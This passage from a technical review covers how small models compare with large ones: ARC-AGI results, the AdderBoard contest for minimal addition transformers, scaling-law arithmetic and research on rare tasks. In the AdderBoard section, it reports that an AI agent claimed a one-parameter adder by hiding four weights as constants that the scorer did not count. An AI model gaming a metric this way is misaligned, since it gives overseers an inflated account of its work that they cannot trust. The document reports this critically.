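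| NVIDIA team (2025) | 4 billion | Yes | 24.03 | Private set |
| Frieder's entry (2026) | 176 billion | Yes | 87.22 | Public leaderboard |

The 76-million-parameter model is a striking result for small networks. In about a year, scores for models trained from scratch rose from 8% to 36%, surpassing the pretrained system that won in 2025. But the best pretrained systems improved even more and now solve more than twice as many tasks.

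Large pretrained models are not necessarily more expensive to use than small networks. ARC Prize paid $1.68 per task to run HRM on ARC-AGI-2, about four times the Kaggle limit, because HRM has to train on each new set of tasks before it can answer. Frieder's model had already been trained on a large amount of other data, and the limit does not count the cost of that training. The model could read the examples directly, write programs that might produce them, and test those programs before answering. A program that passes is an explicit algorithm, which TRM never produces.

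Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the benchmark. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC color names for numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The private tasks were still new to the model, but it had probably seen many similar ones. HRM and TRM also train on public ARC tasks, but on nothing else.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A network that turns one grid into another would have to be redesigned to play them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from move to move, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with only its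 own notes. GPT-6 Astra often wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to plan its moves.

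## 2026: the smallest transformers that add

Addition takes far fewer parameters than the puzzles did. In February 2026 the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the problem into an open contest called AdderBoard. By March a trained model could do the task with 57 parameters, and in October an AI agent designed a model with five.

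### The rules

A model qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. The test also includes ten fixed edge cases, such as the longest possible carries. AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded models separately. For trained models, a general-purpose training method has to find the weights from data. For hand-coded models, people may set the weights directly, which shows that a transformer of that size can represent addition but not that training would find those weights.

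Several rules prevent the surrounding program from doing the addition. The model must have at least one attention layer and write the answer one digit at a time, with each new digit becoming part of its input. The code that runs the model may not pair up digits or keep track of a carry. Papailiopoulos suggests checking whether the same code would work for a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose the format of the problem, and many put the lowest digits first.

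The parameter count includes each distinct number once, even if the network uses it many times. It also includes learned codes for digit positions, but not fixed ones.

### From thousands to dozens

The table shows some of the entries, with two later models that came from outside the stored rankings.

| Parameters | Weights | Accuracy (%) | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Trained | 100 | Papailiopoulos, with Claude Code |
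| 1,644 | Trained | 99.04 | Papailiopoulos, with Codex |
| 311 | Trained | 99.999 | rezabyt |
| 62 | Trained | 100 | tbukic |
| 57 | Trained | 100 | Zarechnev, with Claude |
| 36 | Hand-coded | 100 | alexlitz |
| 10 | Hand-coded | 100 | lokimorty |
| 5 | Hand-coded by an AI agent | 100 | Ganesan |

Early in the contest, several people found that accuracy collapsed when models learning ten-digit addition had fewer than about 800 parameters. This limit applied only to the designs they were using. Later entrants got below it by using the same weights for several jobs and replacing tables of numbers with short formulas.

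*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes twelve such steps from a 242-parameter model to one with 57. After each round of training, Zarechnev and Claude looked for parameters the model could do without. For example, one version could place the digits on an ellipse, but training made its two widths almost equal, so they replaced the ellipse with a circle and saved a parameter. In another version, one row of weights had shrunk nearly to zero, and removing it saved three more.

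Some restrictions failed in one version and worked in a smaller one. In a version that represented each token as a vector of six numbers, sharing normalization weights across three parts of the network cut accuracy to 61.5%. In a version with vectors of five numbers and a single attention head, the same sharing did no harm. A failed attempt to shrink a network is therefore weak evidence that it has reached its minimum size.

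### Inside the 57-parameter model

The model has one layer and one attention head. Its vectors use two numbers for the digit and three for the position.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Radius, starting angle and spacing of the digits | 3 |
| Position code for the eleventh digit of the answer | 3 |
| Position code for the equals sign | 3 |
| Weights that compare positions | 12 |
| Angle that makes this comparison one-sided | 1 |
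| Output of attention | 10 |
| Inputs to the two hidden units | 10 |
| Matrix shared by attention, the hidden units and the final scores | 10 |
| Normalization | 5 |
| Total | 57 |

The digits 0 to 9 lie on an arc of a circle with radius 11.07, about 7.7 degrees apart. Three numbers are enough to place all ten. The position codes for the ten columns lie on a ring and rise slightly with each step:

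position i = (3.5 cos(36° × i), 3.5 sin(36° × i), 0.15 × i)

The matching digits of the two inputs and the answer share a code, much as in the models of Cho and colleagues. These codes are fixed, so they add nothing to the parameter count. Attention compares only positions, and the learned angle lets it distinguish the column ahead from the column behind. According to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the next larger version, each step finds the two input digits it needs in this way.

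Attention gives these two digits roughly equal weight, which produces the midpoint between their places on the arc. The midpoint of x and y lies in the direction of (x + y)/2, which gives the sum. The Pizza networks also used midpoints, but had trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Here the digits take up less than a fifth of the circle, so even the midpoint of 0 and 9 is 82% as far from the center as the digits are.

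In 47 + 85, the units digits (7 and 5) and the tens digits (4 and 8) each add up to 12, so both midpoints lie in the direction of 6. But the model has to write 2 in the units column and 3 in the tens column, so it also needs the carry information.

The model can work out the carry by comparing the answer digit it has just written with the sum of the two digits in that column, as in the construction of Cho and colleagues. If the column produced a carry, the sum is 9 or 10 more than the answer digit. Otherwise, the sum is equal to the answer digit or 1 less. The table shows the carry at each step of the example, starting with the units.

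| Column | Sum of the two digits | Check on the previous column | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | None | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 = 12 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 = 0 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

The two hidden units compute the yes-or-no results that determine carries. With only one, the model got about 60% of individual digits right. The final step compares the result with the ten points on the arc and outputs the digit that fits best.

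Zarechnev gives two accounts of where the carry information comes from. In his introduction, he says that the model predicts carries from the input digits alone, as fast adding circuits in computer chips do. He later says that sharing more weights led training to another method, which passes carries along through the answer. The table above shows the second method. It is simpler because it only has to check one earlier column, whereas a model that uses the inputs alone may have to look back through all the earlier columns.

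### Training on rare carries

In random sums, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits start a carry, and each further column passes it on one time in ten. In a ten-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least k columns can start in 10 − k places, so the share of sums with such a carry is about

(10 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1^k

| Columns the carry passes through | Share of random sums | Expected number in 10,000 sums |
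|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1 in 317 | 32 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 2.7 |
| At least 5 | 1 in 44,000 | 0.2 |
| At least 7 | 1 in 7.4 million | 0.001 |
| All 9 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 0.000005 |

A network trained on random sums therefore gets almost no practice with the hardest cases. Zarechnev at first made 30% of the training examples rich in carries and reduced that share whenever the model became accurate. This created a cycle in which accuracy rose, the hard examples disappeared, accuracy fell and the hard examples came back. With these settings, a 75-parameter model learned to add with only about one in ten random seeds.

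He then raised the share to 80% and lowered it to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model was doing. All three seeds he tried with a 74-parameter model succeeded. If the true success rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen once in a thousand attempts, so the improvement is probably real. But the method may not always work, since a 50% success rate would produce this result one time in eight. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the extra carries from that of the fixed schedule.

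The 57-parameter model used nearly the same method and grokked after 44,000 steps. A full training run takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. Zarechnev lists only one seed known to work at this size, so we can't tell from his results how reliably a model this small learns to add.

The rarity of long carries also weakens the contest's test. A model may get 100 of the 10,000 random sums wrong, so it could fail on every carry in the table above and still qualify. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu planned a network that would ignore some of the longer carries and admitted this was "somewhat hacking the 99% target".

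A model that failed on every carry through five or more columns would still have about an 80% chance of a perfect score on the random sums. The best entries also passed the ten edge cases, so they are less likely to have this flaw.

Memorization is much easier to rule out. In ordinary 32-bit precision, 57 parameters hold 1,824 bits. The answer to a random ten-digit sum takes about 34 bits to store, so the network could store only about 54 answers. A model this small must calculate the sums to get 10,000 unseen ones right.

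### An adder with five parameters

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that gives AI agents research problems and up to an hour per attempt. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the rules of AdderBoard but no earlier solution. In eight minutes, for $1.05, it designed a transformer with five parameters and set all of them without training. The model got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets. The previous record was ten parameters under strict counting, or six if a disputed entry is included.

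The input consists of the first number, a zero, the second number and another zero, with the lowest digits first. Matching digits are always 11 places apart, and the fixed position code repeats every 11 places, so attention can find them easily. One attention head averages the two digits in the current column. A second head looks at the previous column and produces

(s − o)/3

where s is the sum of that column's input digits and o is the answer digit already written there. As in the example above, s − o is 9 or 10 after a carry and 0 or −1 otherwise. The result is therefore at least 3 or at most 0, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases.

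The model then gives each possible digit k the score

cos(36° × (column sum + carry − k))

This is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition, with ten numbers around the circle instead of 113. The tens column of 47 + 85 adds 4, 8 and a carried 1 to make 13. The digit 3 is ten steps from 13, which is a full turn around the circle, so it scores 1. Its neighbors, 2 and 4, score 0.81.

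One of the five parameters is the 36-degree angle, and another doubles the average of the two digits to get their sum. The others are the carry threshold and two numbers that control how sharply the model selects digits and determines the carry.

### What training costs

The smallest hand-coded models are much smaller than the smallest trained ones, which suggests that a network needs spare parameters for training to succeed. Zarechnev compared his trained model with three hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and estimated that training needs 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding. He thinks some of the extra parameters go into normalization, which seemed necessary for training, and into carry decisions that are less sharp than the hand-coded ones.

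But the ratio depends heavily on which hand-coded model is used for comparison. It would be 5.7 with the ten-parameter entry and 11.4 with the five-parameter design. It would also fall if someone trained a smaller model, because 57 parameters is only the smallest size at which anyone in this project has succeeded.

The hand-coded models may also use methods that training is unlikely to find. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how the 36-parameter entry uses attention to add the two numbers all at once. Attention falls off tenfold with each position, so each digit gets the right power of ten. The model holds the total as a single number and writes out its digits from left to right. This method needs more precision than networks normally have in training, and the model's designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it. Part of the gap between hand-coded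 and trained models therefore comes from comparing two different algorithms.

A fairer comparison would train a hand-coded architecture from random weights many times, adding parameters until most runs succeeded. It would also count the whole search for the architecture, which Zarechnev spread over nine research sessions, and not only the five-minute training run at the end.

### What the parameter count leaves out

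Small differences in the record depend on what counts as a parameter, which the designer of the 36-parameter model calls "obviously opinion." That model has 95 nonzero weights, or 36 without counting identity matrices, which copy numbers unchanged. With some design changes and without counting the embedding, the total could be about 12. The *TinyAdder* code includes a nine-parameter version that generates many weights from a few numbers, which pushes the rules, according to a comment in the file.

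A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm has stricter counting rules. *About the Addition Competition*, Paradigm's description of the contest, also counts parameters that training never changes and most other numbers stored with the model. The 57-parameter model has ten fixed numbers, four for the ring of positions and six zeros. If its code stored them as parameters, its total under these rules would be at least 67.

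After the five-parameter result in Ganesan's experiments, an AI agent in another session reported a one-parameter transformer after two and a half minutes. It had written four of the weights into the program as constants, which the scoring program did not count. When asked about possible objections, the agents acknowledged that a reviewer might see "weights hidden in the architecture". Counting those four constants brought the total back to five. That total still excludes the number 11, a constant the network needs to align the digits. AdderBoard doesn't count it because it belongs to a fixed position code.

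A lower parameter count also need not mean a smaller description, because parameters differ in how much information they hold. The 36-parameter model needs 64-bit numbers because its running total has eleven digits, too many for 32-bit precision. At full precision, its parameters take 2,304 bits, more than the 1,824 bits of the trained 57-parameter model, although many of its weights are simple values that could be stored in far fewer bits.

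These models work only at the length they were designed for, so their results are not evidence of length generalization. The 57-parameter model applies the same weights to every column, so it has learned a more general rule than a row of ten separate adders. But its ring has ten positions, and an eleventh would have the same angle as the first. The five-parameter model has a similar limit because its position code repeats every 11 places.

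Most importantly, the parameter count omits what the designers already knew about addition. In the 57-parameter model, fixed position codes mark which digits belong together, and the numbers are written in reverse order. Lee and colleagues trained a far larger model in ordinary notation without that help, and it still made mistakes on three-digit sums. The difference in performance comes from the format, the architecture and the training method, so it can't be used to estimate how much size matters.

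Liu used even more prior knowledge and left out attention. His trained network has 181 parameters and processes small groups of neighboring columns, which suits addition because carries move from one column to the next. It learned weights for these columns in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, the powers of ten he had expected. He estimates that a recurrent network, which can pass the carry along directly, would need fewer than ten parameters.

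However, some of the knowledge built into the 57-parameter model came from training larger versions. Through gradient descent, those versions had learned to place the digits on a near-perfect circle and the positions close to a regular ring. Zarechnev then built these arrangements into the smaller model, so it didn't have to learn them.

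## 2026: why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss

The 57-parameter adder had to learn only addition. A language model is trained on text that mixes addition with grammar, geography and much else, and its size affects which of these it learns. Huang and colleagues asked whether more data can make up for a model's smaller size and, where it can't, what the model fails to learn.

### Loss that more data cannot remove

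In the Chinchilla formula for loss, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, a model with N parameters has a size penalty, A/N^a, that no amount of data D reduces. A larger model has a smaller size penalty, but it also has a data penalty, B/D^b, because it trains on finite data. A small model with unlimited data can match the larger model's loss only if its size penalty is no bigger than the larger model's two penalties combined.

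Suppose the larger model makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. At the best split, a small exchange of this kind no longer changes the loss, which means that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* derives the same condition by calculus. The data penalty is therefore a/b times the size penalty, and the larger model's loss above E is

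(1 + a/b) × A/N^a

A smaller model with n parameters and unlimited data has a loss above E of A/n^a. It never catches up if

N/n > (1 + a/b)^(1/a)

The exponents come from fits to real training runs. Besides the original fit and its correction, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit in which the two exponents are equal. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits the formula to newer transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters.

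| Fit | Size exponent a | Data exponent b | Largest size ratio at which the smaller model can catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7 |
| Merrill and colleagues | 0.252 | 0.213 | 22 |

With the corrected constants, a model needs at least 10.7 billion parameters to match the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Models close to that minimum need far more training data and compute. A 20-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens instead of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, and 3.3 times the compute. A 12-billion-parameter model would need about 1,300 trillion tokens.

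Huang and colleagues make this argument with the wrong exponents. They give 0.46 and 0.51 as Chinchilla's values for a and b, which would put the ratio at about 4. Hoffmann and colleagues report those numbers as the rates at which the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute, and the two numbers come from different estimation methods. Huang and colleagues also assume that the loss falls faster with size when data is unlimited than when compute is limited. In the formula, both losses fall at the same rate and differ only by the factor 1 + a/b. Their conclusion still holds with these corrections, because a small enough model still never catches up.

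However, the Chinchilla formula may not hold for unlimited data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits existing runs well but predicts worse the further it extrapolates to larger amounts of compute, and unlimited data is the most extreme extrapolation possible. The formula also describes only the average loss, so we can't use it to identify which skills the smaller model lacks.

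### Useful features come first

To find out what small models miss, Huang and colleagues built a mixture of 32 tasks that was simple enough to analyze exactly. In each task, the network received 1,024 random numbers and had to compute certain weighted sums of them, called features. No two tasks shared a feature. The network compressed the input into N numbers, one for each neuron, so it could keep at most N features across all tasks.

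Each feature has a strength, which measures how much it contributes to the right answers in its task. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. Missing a feature increases the average loss by that feature's utility, so the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.950, 0.238, 0.106 and 0.059, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of only 0.050. A network with four neurons should therefore use all four for the common task. It could learn the rare task's strongest feature if it trained on that task alone, but on this mixture it needs a fifth neuron to do so.

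Trained networks behaved as the theory predicted. When each task had just one feature, a network with N neurons learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. When the tasks had several features and differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, but utility still did. Most networks trained for 100,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues extended training to a million steps at six widths, and the tasks that had not fitted still showed no improvement. In these simple linear networks, more data did not make up for having too few neurons.

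### Learned and then overwritten

Huang and colleagues use a single-neuron network trained on two tasks to explain why narrow networks keep forgetting what they learn about a rare task. Let θ measure how far the neuron has turned toward the rare task. When θ is small, each update for the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, 82% of the progress remains after 10 common updates and 13% after 100.

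A wider network has room for the common tasks, and once it has learned them, they barely change its weights. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of the loss remaining on them. If that loss falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the limit on the update falls to a tenth. With smaller updates from the common tasks, progress on the rare task can build up.

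The narrow network forgets the rare feature because keeping it would mean losing a common feature with a higher utility, which would raise its average loss. Timing matters as well as frequency. The researchers withheld a rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps, then presented it in one concentrated batch so that its overall frequency stayed the same. With longer gaps, every network had learned less of the task by the end, and the effect was much larger in narrow networks than in wide ones.

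### Rare tasks in language model training

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two tasks to this text, neither of which the models could have encountered elsewhere.

The researchers picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first token's number was smaller. In "resort zebrafish pony", for example, "pony" meant yes. In the other task, addition modulo 100, the third token stood for the sum. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch of training text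 to one in every ten batches, or 5,000 in a full run.

Larger models learned the tasks even when the training data included them less often, and they also gave correct answers for pairs that were not in the data. Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when the task was frequent enough. Nanda and colleagues had trained a network of about 227,000 parameters to do this kind of addition, so the smaller OLMo models were probably big enough for it, but they failed to learn it alongside the rest of their training data.

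With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task, though larger models reached a given loss with less data. With one example per batch, the smaller models leveled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Size therefore seems to speed up the learning of fairly common tasks and to make some rare ones learnable at all.

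Huang and colleagues also checked for interference directly by comparing the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. Their measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide swings from batch to batch, and below 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with much smaller swings. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation measured on neurons chosen for their importance to one task. The researchers present their account as one of several that may all be partly right, and they did not test models trained far beyond the usual amount of data.

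### When tasks help each other

The 32 regression tasks had no features in common, so learning one could never help with another. Real tasks often share features. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this overlap can reduce the size a model needs.

The researchers trained very small transformers, which ran a single layer four times, on nested expressions such as the maximum of 3 and the sum of 4 and 5. The models wrote out their intermediate steps. For each operation, they estimated how many parameters a model needed to reach 80% of the best accuracy. All the sums and products were modular, and whether the modulus was prime made a large difference.

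| Task | Trained with | Effect on the size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, modulus not prime | Multiplication | 3.6 times smaller |
| Addition, prime modulus | Multiplication | No clear change |
| Addition | Alternately adding and subtracting | No benefit |
| Addition | Maximum and median, learned beforehand | 7 times smaller |
| Multiplication, prime modulus | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller |
| Multiplication, prime modulus | Maximum and addition | About 1.3 times larger |

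Both and colleagues explain the pattern by how the models represent numbers. A model that learns multiplication modulo 20 groups numbers by properties such as whether they are even. These groups also help with addition, because the sum of two even numbers is still even after wrapping around at 20. This fails modulo 7, where 4 + 4 wraps around to 1. Models trained only on addition arranged the numbers differently from models trained only on alternating addition and subtraction, even though the two tasks look alike to a person. Training on both tasks disrupted both arrangements.

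A test with a scrambled addition table supports this explanation. The researchers kept the table symmetric but assigned the answers at random, so the model could not use properties of numbers. On this table, adding maximum and median to the training made results worse. The paper reports the mixed model's accuracy as 60% in one place and about 20% in another, but both are failures. It also reports that the mixture needed twice as many parameters. For another task, combining rearrangements of objects, the main text reports a five- to sixfold reduction in parameters, but an appendix gives 1,900 parameters versus 1,100.

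Some models below these sizes can also represent addition. In one experiment, a model trained only on addition stayed at about 15% accuracy. Another model of the same size got over 95% when its training began with a mixture of addition and multiplication and gradually shifted to addition alone. So weights that perform addition exist at that size, and the mixture helped training find them. The models trained on addition alone might also have succeeded with more time, as networks that grok do.

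Training on a mixture of tasks helps when the tasks can use the same features, especially when an easy task teaches features that a hard one needs. It hurts when the tasks need different features and the model lacks the capacity to learn them all. Lee and colleagues had seen both effects when they trained one small model on five kinds of arithmetic.

### Architectures that can do more with the same size

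A change of architecture could also free capacity if it let the network carry out a task more compactly. Transformers have trouble following a long series of swaps, such as cups changing places, but can easily look up something earlier in the text. Recurrent layers have the opposite strengths. Merrill and colleagues combined the two in Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. On a small test that required both skills, tracking changing pointers and then using one to look up a bit, the hybrid design was almost perfect, while the purely recurrent and pure transformer designs got worse as the problems grew.

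It is less obvious why this should help with ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues answer with an extension of the quantization model, in which a network learns many separate tasks in order of usefulness. They assume that the architecture can express most tasks compactly, at a cost of C parameters each, but that a share ε of them would take a larger number, C′, because the network has to approximate them with something like a lookup table. The average cost is then

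C + ε(C′ − C)

If one task in ten takes 11C parameters and the others take C, the average is 2C. Halving the share of 11C tasks lowers the average to 1.5C, so the same list of tasks fits into 25% fewer parameters. The network can use the freed parameters for tasks that were already easy to express. A similar argument applies to data, because filling in a lookup table takes more examples than learning a rule.

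In the full training run, Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than a closely matched transformer to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Merrill and colleagues project from experiments on smaller models that the transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

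They did not find a clear saving in parameters. When they fixed the exponents at the same value for both designs, the constant B in the data penalty was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference too large to be noise. The constants for the size penalty, 70.1 and 71.8, were too close to distinguish. When the exponents were free to vary, the transformer was projected to need fewer parameters than the hybrid if data was plentiful.

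The theory may also be wrong about why the hybrid needs less data. The recurrent layers need negative eigenvalues to track changes reliably. Without them, the hybrid's accuracy on the longest tracking problems fell to 36%, but its loss on ordinary text improved with scale almost as before. The reduction in data is well supported, but something other than the ability to track changes, such as more stable training, may explain it.

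### Small models are harder to tune

Comparisons between sizes can also mislead if the small models are trained with poor hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried hundreds of random combinations of hyperparameters on language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

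If a researcher tries four random combinations, the chance that at least one is good is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. With 16 tries, the chances rise to about 73% and over 99%. A quick search will usually leave the smaller model further from its best, and the difference will look like a benefit of size.

This may be why some studies found that scaling laws break down in small models. Lourie and colleagues saw no recognizable law with four combinations per size, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference. Such a search is practical because small models need so little compute. They estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if data grows in proportion to size.

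They then used small models to determine where a transformer's normalization layers should go, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The answer matched current practice over the sizes they tested. For larger models, the design predicted to do better depended on whether they assumed that both would end at the same minimum loss, so even well-tuned small models are a poor guide to much larger ones.

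Their result also weakens part of the evidence from OLMo. Huang and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for all five sizes, so poor tuning may have contributed to the small models' failures on rare tasks. This concern applies less to the regression experiments, because the theory predicted in advance how wide a network had to be.

### Teaching a rare task without adding parameters

A small model that missed a task in its original training can often learn it later. Lee and colleagues, for example, taught the smallest GPT-3 model to add. But this later training may overwrite something else the model has learned. Multitask learning researchers have developed methods that remove the part of one task's update that conflicts with another's, and Huang and colleagues note that large training runs have used them.

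The spacing of examples also matters. OLMo models learned a comparison task better when Huang and colleagues put one example in every batch than when they put 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Spreading rare material evenly through the training data requires no extra data or compute.

The simplest remedy is to show the model more examples of the rare task, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than making the model larger. In the four-neuron network, raising the rare task from 5% to 6% of the data is enough for the rare task's best feature to replace the common task's fourth feature. With ten comparison examples per batch instead of one, the small OLMo models followed the same learning path as the large ones. Ten examples take up only about 40 of the 4.2 million tokens in a batch.

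That takes up very little of each batch for one task, but someone has to know which task the model will need and be able to produce examples of it. It also can't work for every rare task at once, because the tasks compete for space in the batch. Ten examples per batch for each of a million tasks would be ten million examples, far more than a batch can hold.

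## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over whether scale is still needed

The OLMo experiments suggest that a better mix of training data can sometimes replace extra parameters. In 2025 several well-known researchers went further and argued that making models larger was no longer the best way to improve them. Others answered that the strong small models of the time got much of their ability from larger ones.

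### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, whose former laboratory at Cohere built the multilingual Aya models, made the case against relying on scale in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. Hooker found the same pattern over two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

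The scaling laws predict part of this pattern. The table applies the Chinchilla formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, to three of these models. Training compute is about six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
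| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |

The formula puts BLOOM almost level with Llama-3 8B because BLOOM had so little training data for its size. Llama also used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. The formula still puts Falcon clearly ahead of Llama. It treats all text as equally useful and does not account for training after pretraining, so better data and fine-tuning probably explain why Llama wins. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to such methods, which add little training compute. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while scores on particular tasks often follow no regular curve.

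The leading models had also stopped growing for a while. Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but by the end of 2024 the best models were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4, as Erdil reported in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024).

Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the Neural GPU and cofounded OpenAI, was the most surprising critic. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes him as saying "We need to go back to the age of research". But *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which calls it premature to declare model scaling dead, quotes him telling Reuters in 2024 that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". He seems to object to repeating the same kind of pretraining at a larger size, not to using large computers.

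### Learning from a larger model

Hooker lists distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, as one of the methods. Distillation is also the basis for the best reply to her argument, because the small model could not be made without the larger one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented a clear case in January 2025. Its 671-billion-parameter model, R1, had learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them. It also tried reinforcement learning directly on one of the smaller models. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students.

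| Model | Parameters | Main source of its reasoning ability | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | R1's examples | 28.9 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | R1's examples | 72.6 |
| R1 | 671 billion | Its own reinforcement learning | 79.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter model was large enough to solve most of the problems, but it did not learn to do so from its own attempts. The larger model found good solutions that the smaller one could then copy. More reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller model needed the larger one's solutions.

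Small models can learn some tasks without a stronger model as a teacher. Addition is one, because a few lines of code can generate unlimited correct sums to train on. But no short program can produce good answers to open-ended questions, so those examples must come from people, which is expensive, or from a stronger model.

Large models can also rewrite training text. Web pages mix reasoning with many incidental facts, and a model trained on them has to learn both. If a large model rewrites the pages to remove most of the incidental facts, a smaller model can use its parameters for the reasoning. On this view, large models have to come first because they produce the training text for smaller ones.

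*When will language models be good enough?* mentions many reports that open models small enough to run on modest consumer hardware are approaching the usefulness of late-2025 closed models for programming. This helps people who want existing abilities cheaply. It is less useful to a company trying to build the first model with a new ability, which has no better model to copy.

### Skills shrink faster than facts

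Chaojun Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly small models were improving in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective count is the size that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They fitted the trend on 29 open models, and *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives the resulting doubling time as about 3.3 months. Later work uses 3.5.

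If density doubles every 3.5 months, it grows almost elevenfold in a year. A model with 6.5 billion parameters could then match a 70-billion-parameter model released a year earlier, and three years after the larger model's release, 56 million parameters would be enough. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability accurately, so the trend describes only scores on a particular set of benchmarks.

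It fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports tests of 100 open models on factual questions, with this fitted formula for their accuracy:

accuracy = constant + 0.149 × log₁₀(parameters) + trend × months

A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though models of a given size had improved on reasoning benchmarks.

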